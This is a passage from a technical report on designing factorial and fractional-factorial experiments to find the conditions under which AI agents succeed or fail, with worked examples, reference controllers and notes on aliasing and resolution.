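# Factorial experiments for finding the conditions under which an AI agent succeeds or fails

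## What the experiment asks and the terms it uses

A factorial experiment varies several conditions together, in a planned pattern, and records the outcome under each combination. Statisticians developed the method for agricultural field trials, and it later spread to industry and the sciences. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads information from its environment, takes an action such as running a command or querying a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. An evaluator can use a factorial experiment to change features of that environment, such as the length of the task or the number of irrelevant tools, and find out which of them affect whether the agent succeeds or fails.

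Most evaluations are instead benchmarks, which give an agent a fixed collection of tasks and report the share it completed. This score doesn't show the conditions under which the agent succeeds or fails. An agent that scores 70% might succeed seven times in ten on every kind of task, or it might do well on most tasks and badly on one kind, which would matter to a company about to give it that kind of work. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, observe that a long task may need little planning if each next action is obvious, while a short one may fail because a value the agent needs is no longer in view. Planning and memory problems need different remedies, but a completion rate doesn't distinguish between them. The position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the available test environments. Realistic ones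 tend to favour task success over explanation, and abstract ones isolate a single capacity but lack complexity. The paper proposes building controlled changes into realistic environments, which a factorial experiment requires.

Before varying the environment, the evaluator must define what counts as the agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, show how much of a score can come from outside the model. For example, when the record of a task grows too long for the model to read at once, one program discards the oldest messages and another summarises them, and the same model may succeed with one and fail with the other. They compare this to testing two wing sections in a wind tunnel under matched airflow and mounting, where the measurements are sound but hold only for those conditions. This report therefore uses *agent configuration*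 to mean the model together with its tools, prompt, compute budget and *harness*, the program that runs the model in a loop and executes its actions. The agent configuration stays fixed while the environment changes.

### A small example

Suppose an evaluator is testing an agent that updates records in a database, and suspects that two features of the environment affect whether the agent succeeds. A *factor* is a feature that the experimenter sets deliberately, and a *level* is one of its values. The first factor here is task length, with levels of 10 and 40 steps. The second is the visibility of the current state, which also has two levels. The environment displays the current values either after every action or only at the start, in which case the agent has to keep track of its own changes. Anand and colleagues use a visibility factor that is nearly the same, and they point out that hiding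 the values destroys no information, because an agent with perfect memory could reconstruct them.

Two factors at two levels make four combinations, or *cells*. One attempt by the agent at one task in one cell is an *episode*, and what the evaluator measures in each episode is the *response*, in this case success or failure. The evaluator runs many episodes per cell and gets these hypothetical success rates, which for now stand in for the true probabilities:

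| | State shown | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 85% |
| 40 steps | 85% | 20% |

A more cautious evaluator might change one factor at a time, starting from the baseline of short tasks and visible state, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Lengthening the task lowers success to 85%, and so does hiding the state while keeping the task short. Both changes look harmless. If their effects simply added up, an agent facing both would succeed 80% of the time, but it actually succeeds only 20% of the time. The evaluator misses this failure because returning to the baseline before each change means never running the cell that combines long tasks with hidden state. The 2×2 factorial design includes that cell because it runs all four.

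The *main effect* of a factor is the change in the average response when that factor moves from low to high, averaged over the levels of the other factors. For task length:

(85 + 20)/2 − (90 + 85)/2 = 52.5 − 87.5 = −35 percentage points.

The table is symmetric, so hiding the state also has a main effect of −35 points. The main effect of lengthening the task averages a 5-point drop when the state is visible and a 65-point drop when it is hidden. A reader who saw only the main effects would overestimate the danger of long tasks when the state is visible and badly underestimate it when the state is hidden.

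The *interaction* is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. The simplest measure subtracts one effect of length from the other:

(20 − 85) − (85 − 90) = −65 − (−5) = −60 percentage points.

That is the gap between the 80% that addition predicts and the 20% that the agent achieves. Many textbooks halve this difference so that it has the same precision as a main effect, which would give −30, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which convention each follows. Anand and colleagues do not halve it. Their design is much larger, with 192 cells, and some of its factors have three or four levels. They define a main effect as the success rate at the highest level minus the rate at the lowest, averaged with equal weight over all combinations of the other factors. The size of an interaction also depends on whether the analyst works in percentage points or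 in odds, which is an issue for the analysis of pass/fail data.

The four cells average to 70%, so the agent would get the score mentioned earlier on a benchmark that drew equally from them. If only one task in twenty combined length with hidden state, and the rest came equally from the other three cells, the same agent would score 83%.

Running all the combinations can also take fewer episodes than changing one factor at a time. With 100 episodes in each of four cells, 400 in all, an evaluator can estimate the main effect of length by comparing 200 long episodes with 200 short ones, and can use the same 400 episodes to estimate the main effect of hidden state. Changing one factor at a time would require 200 episodes in each of three cells, 600 in all, for comparisons of equal size. However, each further two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so ten factors make 1,024. Fractional designs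 run only a planned subset of the cells, but leave some effects indistinguishable from one another.

### The boundary between success and failure

Main effects and interactions describe how success changes across the cells. An evaluator often wants something more direct: under which conditions is this agent reliable enough? Write x for a complete setting of the factors, one value for each, and P(success | x) for the probability that the fixed agent configuration succeeds at that setting. The evaluator picks a required success probability p∗. The *boundary* is then the set of settings at which the agent exactly meets it:

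B(p∗) = {x : P(success | x) = p∗}.

A *threshold* is the value of one factor at which the success probability crosses p∗ while the other factors are held fixed. With one numerical factor, the boundary is usually a single threshold; with two it is a curve, and with three a surface. A non-numerical factor, such as whether the state is visible or hidden, gives a separate boundary for each of its levels. Because the number of steps is a whole number, there may be no setting where the probability is exactly p∗, so the evaluator looks for neighbouring settings whose probabilities fall on either side of p∗.

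The choice of p∗ is a judgement about the cost of failure. Half the attempts may be good enough for an agent that drafts code for a programmer to check, and 95% may be too low for one that moves money. To see what the choice does, add two more task lengths to the example:

| Task length | State shown | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 97% | 96% |
| 10 steps | 90% | 85% |
| 20 steps | 88% | 50% |
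| 40 steps | 85% | 20% |

At p∗ = 50%, the threshold with hidden state is 20 steps. With visible state there is no threshold in the tested range, since the agent still succeeds 85% of the time at 40 steps. At p∗ = 95%, linear interpolation between the rows gives thresholds of about 5.5 steps with hidden state and 6.4 with visible state. Performance is then acceptable only on very short tasks, and hiding the state barely changes the maximum length. For the same agent, an evaluator using p∗ = 50% would therefore warn users about hidden state, while one using 95% would warn them about task length.

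A small change in p∗ shifts the threshold by roughly that change divided by the slope of the success curve, so the threshold moves further where the curve is shallow. With visible state, success falls slowly between 20 and 40 steps, and lowering p∗ from 88% to 85% doubles the threshold from 20 steps to 40. With hidden state, the same change moves it only from about 9 steps to 10. When success declines slowly, a threshold that looks precise can depend on a difference in success rates too small for most experiments to detect.

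The best-known published threshold for AI agents uses one factor, the time a human expert needs for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures and finds the task duration at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, the original estimates were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the 50% figure to 320 minutes after enlarging its set of tasks, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR does not report a 99% threshold, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that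 difficulty for the AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Thresholds are least stable where the curve is this flat.

The time horizon differs from a threshold in a factorial experiment because it does not isolate the effect of task length. Human completion time is a property of tasks that already exist, and a five-hour task differs from a five-minute one in many ways besides length. A success probability of 50% also does not necessarily mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success rates in a factorial experiment are also averages, taken over the tasks in a cell and over repeated attempts. If the tasks in a cell divide sharply into easy and impossible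 ones, the results probably also depend on a feature that the evaluator has not made a factor.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, come closer to the two-factor case. They varied how many facts about its surroundings an agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how heavily its actions depended on those facts, also at four levels. They ran 100 episodes in each of the 16 cells and kept the other features fixed. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 facts and never with 20 or more. With 10 facts, its success rate fell as the dependence grew, so the boundary between success and failure depended mainly on the number of facts. In a navigation task the boundary was diagonal, meaning that the agent could handle fewer facts when its actions depended on them more. Song and Cai read the diagonal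 as a sign of stronger interaction between the factors, but it is weak evidence on its own, because two factors whose effects simply add up can also produce a diagonal boundary.

Song and Cai formally define a "critical point" as the first tested level at which success is below a low mark, provided that success was above a high mark at the previous level and that the drop between the two is large enough. An agent whose success declined gradually from 95% to 5% would have no critical point, but it would still have a boundary at 50% that an evaluator would want to locate.

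### Where the methods come from

John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert used factorial layouts in the nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Ronald Fisher, a statistician there, later supplied the argument for them. He wrote in 1926 that nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", contrary to the standard advice to ask it one question at a time. Frank Yates developed much of the analysis, including a quick way to calculate all the effects by hand. In 1945 David Finney showed how to run only a fraction of the combinations, and in 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced response surfaces, which are formulas fitted to a modest number of runs that predict the outcome at untried settings. Box and Wilson wanted to find the settings that gave the best result, such as the highest chemical yield. An agent evaluator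 can use the same formulas to look for a contour, the line along which success equals p∗.

Box later described an industrial experiment with the same structure as the four-cell example but a better outcome. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF planned eight runs to compare a cheaper cage, the part that holds the balls in place, with the standard one. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to test two more factors in the same eight runs. The cage made little difference. Changing the fit between ball and ring alone raised the bearing's life from 18 units to 23, and changing the heat treatment alone raised it to 21, but both changes together raised it to 106. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades, and Box attributed the late discovery to engineers mostly varying one factor at a time.

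SKF's engineers could test all eight combinations. With more factors, experimenters usually have to leave some combinations out, and the standard methods for doing so assume that main effects dominate and that responses change fairly smoothly between the tested levels. Both assumptions can fail for agents. The hardest case for these methods is a sharp failure that appears only when several conditions coincide, and this is often the failure an evaluator most needs to find.

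### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

In this report, a threshold is a value of an environmental factor, such as 20 steps, at which one fixed agent configuration drops below a chosen success rate. It does not imply a judgement about danger or automatically require a safeguard. AI developers also use the word for a level of dangerous ability that a model reaches as it becomes more capable, at which point the developer should have stronger protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, contains a table that pairs these capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

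## Choosing the factors, their levels and the measure of success

The four-cell example took its factors, their levels and its definition of success as given. An evaluator with a real agent starts from something vaguer, such as a suspicion that the agent loses track of its own changes. The work then goes in roughly this order:

1. List the features of the environment that might matter.
2. Turn each one into a setting that can change alone.
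3. Check what else moves when it changes.
4. Choose the levels with a small pilot.
5. Fix and record everything outside the design.

The evaluator also has to decide what to measure in each episode, preferably before seeing any results from the main run.

### From a suspicion to a setting

In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, written for testers in the US military, O'Brien (2025) suggests starting from a diagram of the whole system and treating every component and connection as a possible source of factors. Her checklists include the number of typing errors in a request, whether the available documents contradict one another, and how many of them the answer has to draw on. Even a simple system has more possible factors than anyone can test, so the evaluator has to choose those most relevant to how people will use the agent.

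Many entries on such a list, such as "ambiguity", are descriptions, and the evaluator needs a setting that produces each one before it can be used as a factor. For the database agent, the setting could be the number of customers who have the name in the request, with one at the low level and five at the high level. O'Brien recommends building some test items in pairs that differ only in the feature of interest, so the request and the rest of the database would stay the same. However, the four extra customers also make the search results longer, and a drop in success could come from the extra reading. To remove that difference, the evaluator could have the low-level search also return four customers with clearly different names.

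*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by keeping the length of the list constant. The agent fills empty slots in a schedule, such as a course timetable, from 25 candidates per slot. Some wrong candidates break a rule about that slot and are easy to eliminate. Others, the decoys, satisfy the slot's rule but break a rule about the whole schedule, such as a limit on total cost. Because the list always has 25 entries, each added decoy replaces an easy wrong answer. The factor therefore varies the mix of wrong answers and does not test the effect of longer lists.

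*How do you select and scale the process variables?*, from NIST's engineering handbook, advises experimenters to check for impossible combinations of settings before they start. Yang and colleagues cross six numbers of empty slots, from 1 to 21, with nine decoy budgets, from 0 to 25. Taken literally, their design includes one empty slot with 25 decoys, which is impossible because a list of 25 that includes the right answer has room for only 24 decoys.

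An impossible cell does more damage when researchers don't notice it and count the agent's failures there as evidence. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including one in which pairs of characters cross a river by boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that this puzzle cannot be solved with a three-person boat and more than five pairs, so failures on the larger versions were not evidence about the models. In reply, *The Illusion of Thinking* restricted the analysis to smaller versions and noted that most models failed with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The finding for this puzzle largely held, but the runs on larger versions were wasted. Checking that a program could solve each task before giving it to the agent would have prevented this.

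### An eight-operation workflow

Anand and colleagues, whose 192-cell design came up earlier, built an artificial workflow to study this kind of problem. Each task consists of eight operations. The environment keeps up to eight registers, each holding a number from 0 to 7. To carry out an operation, the agent names it and picks one of several candidate slots, each with a code. The right slot is the one whose code equals the remainder when the current value of a specified register is divided by the number of candidates. If the register holds 6 and there are four candidates, the agent needs the slot with code 2. Any mistake ends the episode. After a correct choice, the environment adds a known amount to one of the registers, wrapping round to 0 after 7.

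The evaluator controls four things:

- **Dependency depth** (1, 2, 4 or 8): the longest chain of operations that the agent must carry out in order.
- **Candidate count** (2, 4 or 8): the number of slots to choose from in each operation.
- **Register width** (1, 2, 4 or 8): the number of registers in use.
- **Snapshots** (on or off): whether the environment repeats all current values after each operation, or shows them only at the start and then reports each change.

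Every successful episode takes exactly eight calls, whatever the settings, which keeps difficulty separate from length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 67% of 40-step tasks, even if the steps are no harder. In a separate experiment, Anand and colleagues varied the number of operations. A program that could store only two registers succeeded 13% of the time with four operations and never with sixteen.

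The task generator also uses the same seeds with snapshots on and off. Both conditions therefore get the same starting values and operation labels, so the comparison does not depend on which tasks each cell happened to get.

### What else moves with a factor

Even in this small world the controls are not fully independent. Anand and colleagues audited the depth control by counting how many orders of the eight operations are valid. They used two arrangements. Write N for the number of operations, d for the depth and k for N/d. In the *chains* arrangement there are k separate chains of d operations. In the *barriers* arrangement there are d layers of k operations, and the agent must finish each layer before starting the next. The numbers of valid orders are:

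chains: N!/(d!)^k

barriers: (k!)^d

A chain allows only one of the d! possible orders of its operations, so the total of N! is divided by d! for each chain. With barriers, the order of the layers is fixed, and the agent can choose any of the k! orders within each layer.

| Depth | Valid orders, chains | Valid orders, barriers | Operations available at once, chains | Operations available at once, barriers |
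|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,320 | 40,320 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 576 | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 70 | 16 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns average over all the unfinished states that an agent can reach. Greater depth leaves fewer valid orders, which hurts an agent that ignores prerequisites. It also leaves fewer operations to choose from at each step, which might help an agent that follows prerequisites. At depth 2, a program that picks a random order succeeds with probability 1/16 on chains and 1/70 on barriers, although both involve the same amount of work. If an agent did worse on deeper tasks, depth alone would therefore not be enough to explain it.

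The number of prerequisite links changes too. With barriers, it is 0 at depth 1, then rises to 16 before falling to 12 and then 7. The generator does not hold the length of the task description constant either, which could affect a language model's performance.

Padding, such as the extra customers, can remove some couplings. It can't remove the link between depth and valid orders, which is arithmetic, so the evaluator can only calculate that link, report it and describe the result as the effect of the whole change. Using two arrangements also helps, because an effect that depended only on depth would be the same in both.

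Fixed limits can also create couplings. Yang and colleagues stop every episode after 600 steps, and one of their models, MiniMax-M2.1, averaged 454 steps per task. Its longest tasks may have failed because the agent ran out of steps. If so, the number of empty slots is partly a measure of how tight the limit is.

### Programs with known success rates

Before using the workflow on a language model, Anand and colleagues ran it on *reference controllers*, short programs with deliberate handicaps. An evaluator knows in advance which factor should worsen each program's performance, and can often calculate by how much. If the results disagree with these predictions, something is wrong with the experiment.

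Take a program that knows the register's value but checks only s of the b candidates before guessing. It finds the right slot with probability s/b. Otherwise it guesses among the rest, which adds 1/b, so its chance per operation is

p = min{1, (s + 1)/b}.

With four checks and eight candidates, the chance of completing one operation is 5/8, so the chance of completing all eight is (5/8)^8, or about 2.3%. In the experiment, this program succeeded on 2.3% of such tasks with chains and 2.2% with barriers. Every controller's overall success rate was within 0.63 percentage points of the calculated rate.

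The main effects also fell where they should. These are the changes in success, in percentage points, for four of the programs on the chains arrangement:

| Program | Handicap | Depth, 1 to 8 | Candidates, 2 to 8 | Registers, 1 to 8 | Snapshots off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random schedule | ignores prerequisites | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan-1 | checks one candidate, then guesses | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
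| Cache-2 | stores two registers | 0 | −2 | −49 | −49 |

Exact succeeded on every task, which confirms that every task can be solved even with snapshots off. Cache-2 never failed with snapshots on, so its figure for register width is an average of no loss with snapshots on and an almost complete loss with snapshots off.

Reference controllers can also reveal when a factor no longer has its intended effect. In one variant, every operation queried the same register. The nominal width was four or eight, but a program needed to remember only one value, so Cache-2 scored 100%. An evaluator who looked only at the nominal width might have concluded that Cache-2 had a large memory.

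Another variant changed what "hidden state" means by having the environment draw new random values after each operation without showing them. Exact had no observed successes, because no strategy can do better than guessing on the last seven operations. With four candidates, the highest possible success rate is 1 in 4^7, or 1 in 16,384. The database agent could face a similar difference. A better memory solves the problem if the environment hides only the agent's own changes, but the agent needs a way to look up the current values if other people are also editing the records out of sight.

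### The effect depends on the agent's strategy

How much the number of candidates affects difficulty can depend on the program. With snapshots on, Scan-1 completed every task with two candidates, 0.6% with four and none with eight. Anand and colleagues then tried a program that starts by building an index of which slot holds each code. It completed every task at all three levels, but the work moved to the preparation, since the index needs 64 entries for eight operations with eight candidates each. Similarly, in an experiment with 16-operation tasks, a program that computed all sixteen answers from the starting values completed every task, whether four or eight registers were in use.

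A language model that can write code might build such an index itself. If raising the candidate count has no effect on it, that result holds for this agent configuration, but another agent that reads the options one at a time could still fail. The evaluator can check the record of the agent's actions to see which strategy it used.

Retries have a similar effect. In the main experiment, one wrong choice ended the episode. When the environment instead reported the error and allowed another attempt, a version of Cache-2 that remembered which candidates had failed did much better. With snapshots off, it succeeded 0.3% of the time with no errors allowed, 4% with two, 45% with eight and 100% with 56. Success is guaranteed with 56 because the program never repeats a failed candidate, so eight operations with at most eight candidates each can produce at most 56 wrong choices. With 56 errors allowed,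 it needed about 19 calls per task, compared with eight for Exact. If the required success probability is 50%, the program fails in this environment with eight errors allowed and passes with 56. An evaluator therefore has to match the number of errors allowed to the intended use, or make it a factor.

### Choosing levels with a pilot

NIST recommends being "bold, but not foolish" when setting the high and low levels. Levels that are too close together may produce no visible difference in the agent's performance, while levels that are too extreme can make it fail nearly always (a *floor*) or succeed nearly always (a *ceiling*).

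Anand and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model, on eight tasks in each of 32 cells, which crossed two levels of each of the four controls with the two arrangements. The model completed none of the 256 tasks, so every estimated main effect was zero, with a confidence interval of zero width. These intervals are not precise evidence that the factors have no effect, because an agent that fails every task has no room to get worse. Anand and colleagues describe the run as a failed calibration.

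A short pilot would have revealed the problem. The model got only 21 of its 277 decisions right, about 8%. If every operation had that chance of success, the model would complete all eight about once in a billion attempts. The choice of levels also made failure more likely. The lower depth was 2, so every cell had prerequisites, and 162 episodes ended when the model violated one. That error is impossible at depth 1, which the experiments with programs had included. But this model would probably have needed much shorter tasks too. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, completed half the workflows in a 16-episode fraction of a similar design, so the tasks were not impossible.

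Several rules follow for choosing levels.

Before the main run, the evaluator runs a few episodes in the cell that should be easiest and a few in the one that should be hardest. The levels need to be made easier if the agent fails in the easiest cell, and harder if it succeeds in the hardest. If an agent succeeds only 5% of the time under the easiest conditions, harder conditions can lower its success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

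**Many cells should have intermediate success rates.** Rates between roughly 20% and 80% leave room for a factor to help or harm. On tasks with several steps, this can correspond to a narrow range of success rates per step. If eight equally difficult steps must all succeed, that range is about 82% to 97%. The levels should also put some cells on each side of the required success probability p∗, so an evaluator who requires 95% reliability also needs some easier cells that succeed more than 95% of the time.

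**Individual cells need checking as well as the average.** In several of Anand and colleagues' experiments, the program that checks four candidates solved every task with four candidates and almost none with eight, so its average was close to 50%. That average looks ideal, but a level between four and eight candidates would have been more useful for locating the change.

**Intermediate levels are useful where the success rate could plausibly change abruptly.** Cache-2 succeeded on all tasks with snapshots after every operation, on 4.6% with snapshots after every second operation, and on 0.4% with snapshots after every fourth. Testing only the two extremes would have shown that snapshots matter, but not that nearly all the benefit disappears at the first reduction in snapshot frequency.

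**Levels should be chosen by the overall success rate and then kept fixed.** An evaluator who keeps adjusting the levels until the expected effect appears will tend to find it, partly by chance. The pilot episodes should stay out of the main analysis, and the main run should use new tasks. Anand and colleagues followed this practice. After seeing their first results, they designed later experiments, fixed the new plan in advance and used a separate set of seeds.

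Levels that suit one agent may be useless for another. Yang and colleagues measured an average score of 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 84.9% for the largest on the same grid of 54 combinations in six domains. An evaluator studying one fixed agent configuration can choose levels that suit it. An evaluator comparing agents must use common levels, usually over a wider range, so some cells will be uninformative for each agent.

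### Fixing and recording everything else

Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, offer a useful checklist of what to hold fixed. Their framework evaluates agents on particle-physics calculations, and it divides an evaluation configuration into six parts:

| Part | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Task | the objective, fixed inputs, reference answer and grading rules |
| Scaffolding | the task-specific prompt, formulae, data and files supplied at the start |
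| Model | the version, reasoning mode, sampling settings and output limit |
| Harness | the control loop, context handling, built-in tools and stopping rules |
| Tools and skills | added tools and instructions for a particular field, with their versions |
| Provider | the service through which the evaluator reaches the model |

They call all six parts factors because their experiments vary the agent as well as its surroundings. When only the environment varies, the model, harness, tools and provider stay fixed, and the factors come from the task and its supporting material. The provider is easy to forget, but two services offering the same model may add different system instructions or handle context differently. Menzo and colleagues also record the software environment, the limits on resources and cost, any intervention by the evaluator, and infrastructure failures.

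Menzo and colleagues' own experiments show how hard it is to change one part alone. They compared coding agents with and without a set of physics tools. In early runs, GPT models in the Codex harness never called the tools unless told that they were available and preferable. The researchers therefore added a short instruction, but only in the condition with the tools, so the benefit measured for Codex is the combined effect of the tools and the instruction. In a second experiment, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the harness version also differed slightly between the two conditions. They disclose both differences, so readers can interpret the comparisons correctly.

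For every episode, their framework saves the instructions, the agent's actions, the files it produced, the grading evidence and the reason the episode ended. It also saves the requested model name and, where the provider reveals it, the exact version that answered. Infrastructure failures need their own label. When Yang and colleagues randomly rejected 10% of tool calls in one test, scores fell noticeably across the whole grid, especially on tasks with many slots and decoys. If a real network fault rejected calls and nobody recorded it, the evaluator might blame the lower scores on task length. Running the cells in random order makes it less likely that a fault or unannounced model update affecting one afternoon's runs will fall entirely on one level of a factor.

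### Pass/fail or graded results

The boundary defined earlier depends on the probability of success, so the evaluator needs a rule that labels each episode a success or a failure. O'Brien gives two conditions for treating these results as repeated trials with a common probability. Earlier episodes must not influence later ones, for example through text left in the model's context, and the episodes in a cell must be similar enough to be interchangeable. She also notes that success sometimes means declining to answer, as when the documents do not contain the requested fact.

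A pass/fail result doesn't show how close the agent came. In one of Anand and colleagues' experiments with 16-operation tasks, Cache-2 never completed a task, but it completed about six operations on average when consecutive operations used the same register and only two when they jumped between registers. A graded measure, such as the number of operations completed, can therefore reveal an effect even when every run fails. It didn't help much with the half-billion-parameter model, which was so weak that it averaged 0.08 operations out of eight.

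Averages of graded results can also hide important differences in behaviour. In a pilot far too small to estimate the effect of snapshots, Anand and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna on three tasks with snapshots on and three with them off. The mean number of operations completed was almost the same, 5.33 with snapshots and 5.00 without. But with snapshots on, the model finished two tasks and failed the third immediately, while with them off it got partway through all three and finished none.

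The meaning of partial progress also depends on the rules of the environment. In the eight-operation workflow, an error ends the episode, so the number of operations completed measures how far the agent got before its first mistake. It would not measure this if the agent could retry. The number may also be a poor measure of usefulness, because a database with half its records updated can be worse than one the agent never touched.

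Menzo and colleagues combine partial results into a weighted score called *reach*. In their main physics task, the predicted number of particle decays contributes 40% of the score, two boundaries on a graph contribute 15% each, and smaller items make up the rest. When a run needed a score of 0.9 to pass, all 20 runs with the physics tools passed, but only 3 of 20 without them did. They also tried an unweighted criterion, which required the decay prediction and both boundaries to be typically within a factor of 1.5 of the reference. Under this criterion, all 20 runs with the tools still passed, as did 6 of 20 without them. The tools clearly help under either rule, but the success rate without them is twice as high under the second.

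NIST advises against relying only on responses that combine several measurements. In an agent experiment, it is sensible to choose one pass/fail rule in advance for locating the boundary, and to record the individual measurements and the type of the first error as well. The half-billion-parameter model scored zero in every cell, but its errors showed that it usually failed by ignoring prerequisites. Only 6 of the 256 episodes ended because it produced invalid JSON, the text format that the harness required.

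## Testing many factors with a fraction of the combinations

An experiment with k two-level factors has 2^k combinations, so four factors give 16 and seven give 128. Ten factors give 1,024, which would take 51,200 episodes at 50 episodes per combination. The number grows faster when factors have three levels. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors, including the agent, the task and the amount of reasoning effort. Two of the six have three levels, for a total of 144 combinations, and the experimenters ran each one only once.

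NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a *fractional factorial design*, which runs only a planned subset of the cells, for experiments with five or more factors. This advice appears in the handbook chapter that contains *Latin square and related designs*, and it comes from engineering, where every run is expensive. An agent evaluator's spending depends mostly on the number of episodes, not the number of cells. With 400 episodes and four factors, the evaluator can run 50 episodes in each of eight cells or 25 in each of all 16. Each main effect compares 200 episodes with 200 others in both designs, so its precision is about the same, but only the full design keeps all the effects separate. A fraction is worthwhile when there are too many cells to cover, or when each new cell takes work to build and check. If a program can generate any cell without extra work, an evaluator with four or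 five factors should usually run them all.

### Building a half-fraction

Suppose the evaluator of the database agent now suspects four features of the environment:

- **A**, task length: 10 or 40 steps
- **B**, irrelevant tools: none or 20
- **C**, current state: shown or hidden
- **D**, customers who share the requested name: one or five

The evaluator codes the first level of each factor as −1 ("low") and the second as +1 ("high"). To choose eight of the 16 cells, the evaluator lists all eight combinations of A, B and C and sets D in each one to the product ABC. D is therefore high when exactly one or all three of the other factors are high. The last two columns of the table each show the product of a pair of factors.

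| Cell | A | B | C | D = ABC | AC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | + | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Each factor is high in four cells and low in four. Within each of those halves, every other factor is high in two cells and low in two. To estimate an effect, the evaluator subtracts the average success rate where its column is − from the average where it is +. For an interaction, this gives half the difference between differences. This is the textbook convention mentioned earlier, and all interactions in this section use it unless stated otherwise.

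The AC and BD columns are identical, so the evaluator gets the same number for both interactions whatever the agent does. This is *aliasing*, and a short piece of algebra finds every case of it. The rule D = ABC is the design's *generator*. Multiplying both sides by D gives DD = ABCD. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I, so

I = ABCD.

This is the *defining relation*. Multiplying it by any effect and cancelling repeated letters gives that effect's alias. For example, A = A·ABCD = BCD. The complete list is:

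- A = BCD
- B = ACD
- C = ABD
- D = ABC
- AB = CD
- AC = BD
- AD = BC

The equals signs mean that the columns match, not that the effects are the same size. The evaluator's estimate for A is therefore the sum of the A effect and the BCD interaction. The overall average also includes the four-factor interaction ABCD, so the eight cells give eight numbers, each combining two of the 16 quantities that a full design would separate.

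The shorthand for this design is 2^(4−1), which means four factors at two levels with half the cells. In general, a 2^(k−p) design has k factors and p generators, and runs 1/2^p of the cells. With two or more generators, the defining relation also includes their products.

### What each resolution permits

The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The half-fraction above has resolution IV because its only term, ABCD, has four letters.

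In a **resolution III** design, main effects share columns with two-factor interactions. The smallest example has three factors in four cells, with C = AB. Resolution III designs can identify factors with large main effects, as long as interactions are small.

A **resolution IV** design separates main effects from two-factor interactions but aliases some two-factor interactions with each other. An evaluator can learn which factors matter on average and that some pair of factors interacts, but can't always tell which pair.

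**Resolution V** separates all main effects and two-factor interactions from one another, though they can still be mixed with interactions among three or more factors. A design with five factors in 16 cells has this resolution when E = ABCD.

The table shows the smallest standard two-level fractions in NIST's catalogue that reach at least each resolution.

| Factors | All cells | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V |
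|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 128 |

An evaluator who expects pairs of conditions to cause failures needs a design from the last column, which omits fewer combinations. Eight factors can also be tested with a less regular design that has 48 cells.

An example in the handbook shows how much low resolution can distort a result. The full design, with three factors and eight runs, gives the second factor an effect of 1.5. Using only four of those runs, the handbook gets 16 for the same factor. This half-fraction subtracts the interaction between the first and third factors, which is −14.5, from the second factor's effect: 1.5 − (−14.5) = 16. An experimenter with only the four runs would have judged the least important factor to be the most important.

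Experimenters can also create a fractional design informally, by skipping combinations to save money. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, tests agents with and without two additions, labelled "skills" and "meta". For some expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the experimenters ran only the cells with both additions or neither. These two cells are enough to measure the combined benefit, but they don't show which addition helped, because they form a resolution II design, in which the two main effects have the same column.

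### Two conditions that cause failure only together

Now suppose that the database agent succeeds 90% of the time unless the task is long (A) and the state is hidden (C), in which case it succeeds 20% of the time. The number of tools and the shared names make no difference. The eight-cell design includes this combination twice, in cells 6 and 8. With enough episodes to measure the rates exactly, the evaluator finds:

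A: (90 + 90 + 20 + 20)/4 − (90 + 90 + 90 + 90)/4 = 55 − 90 = −35 points

C: 55 − 90 = −35 points

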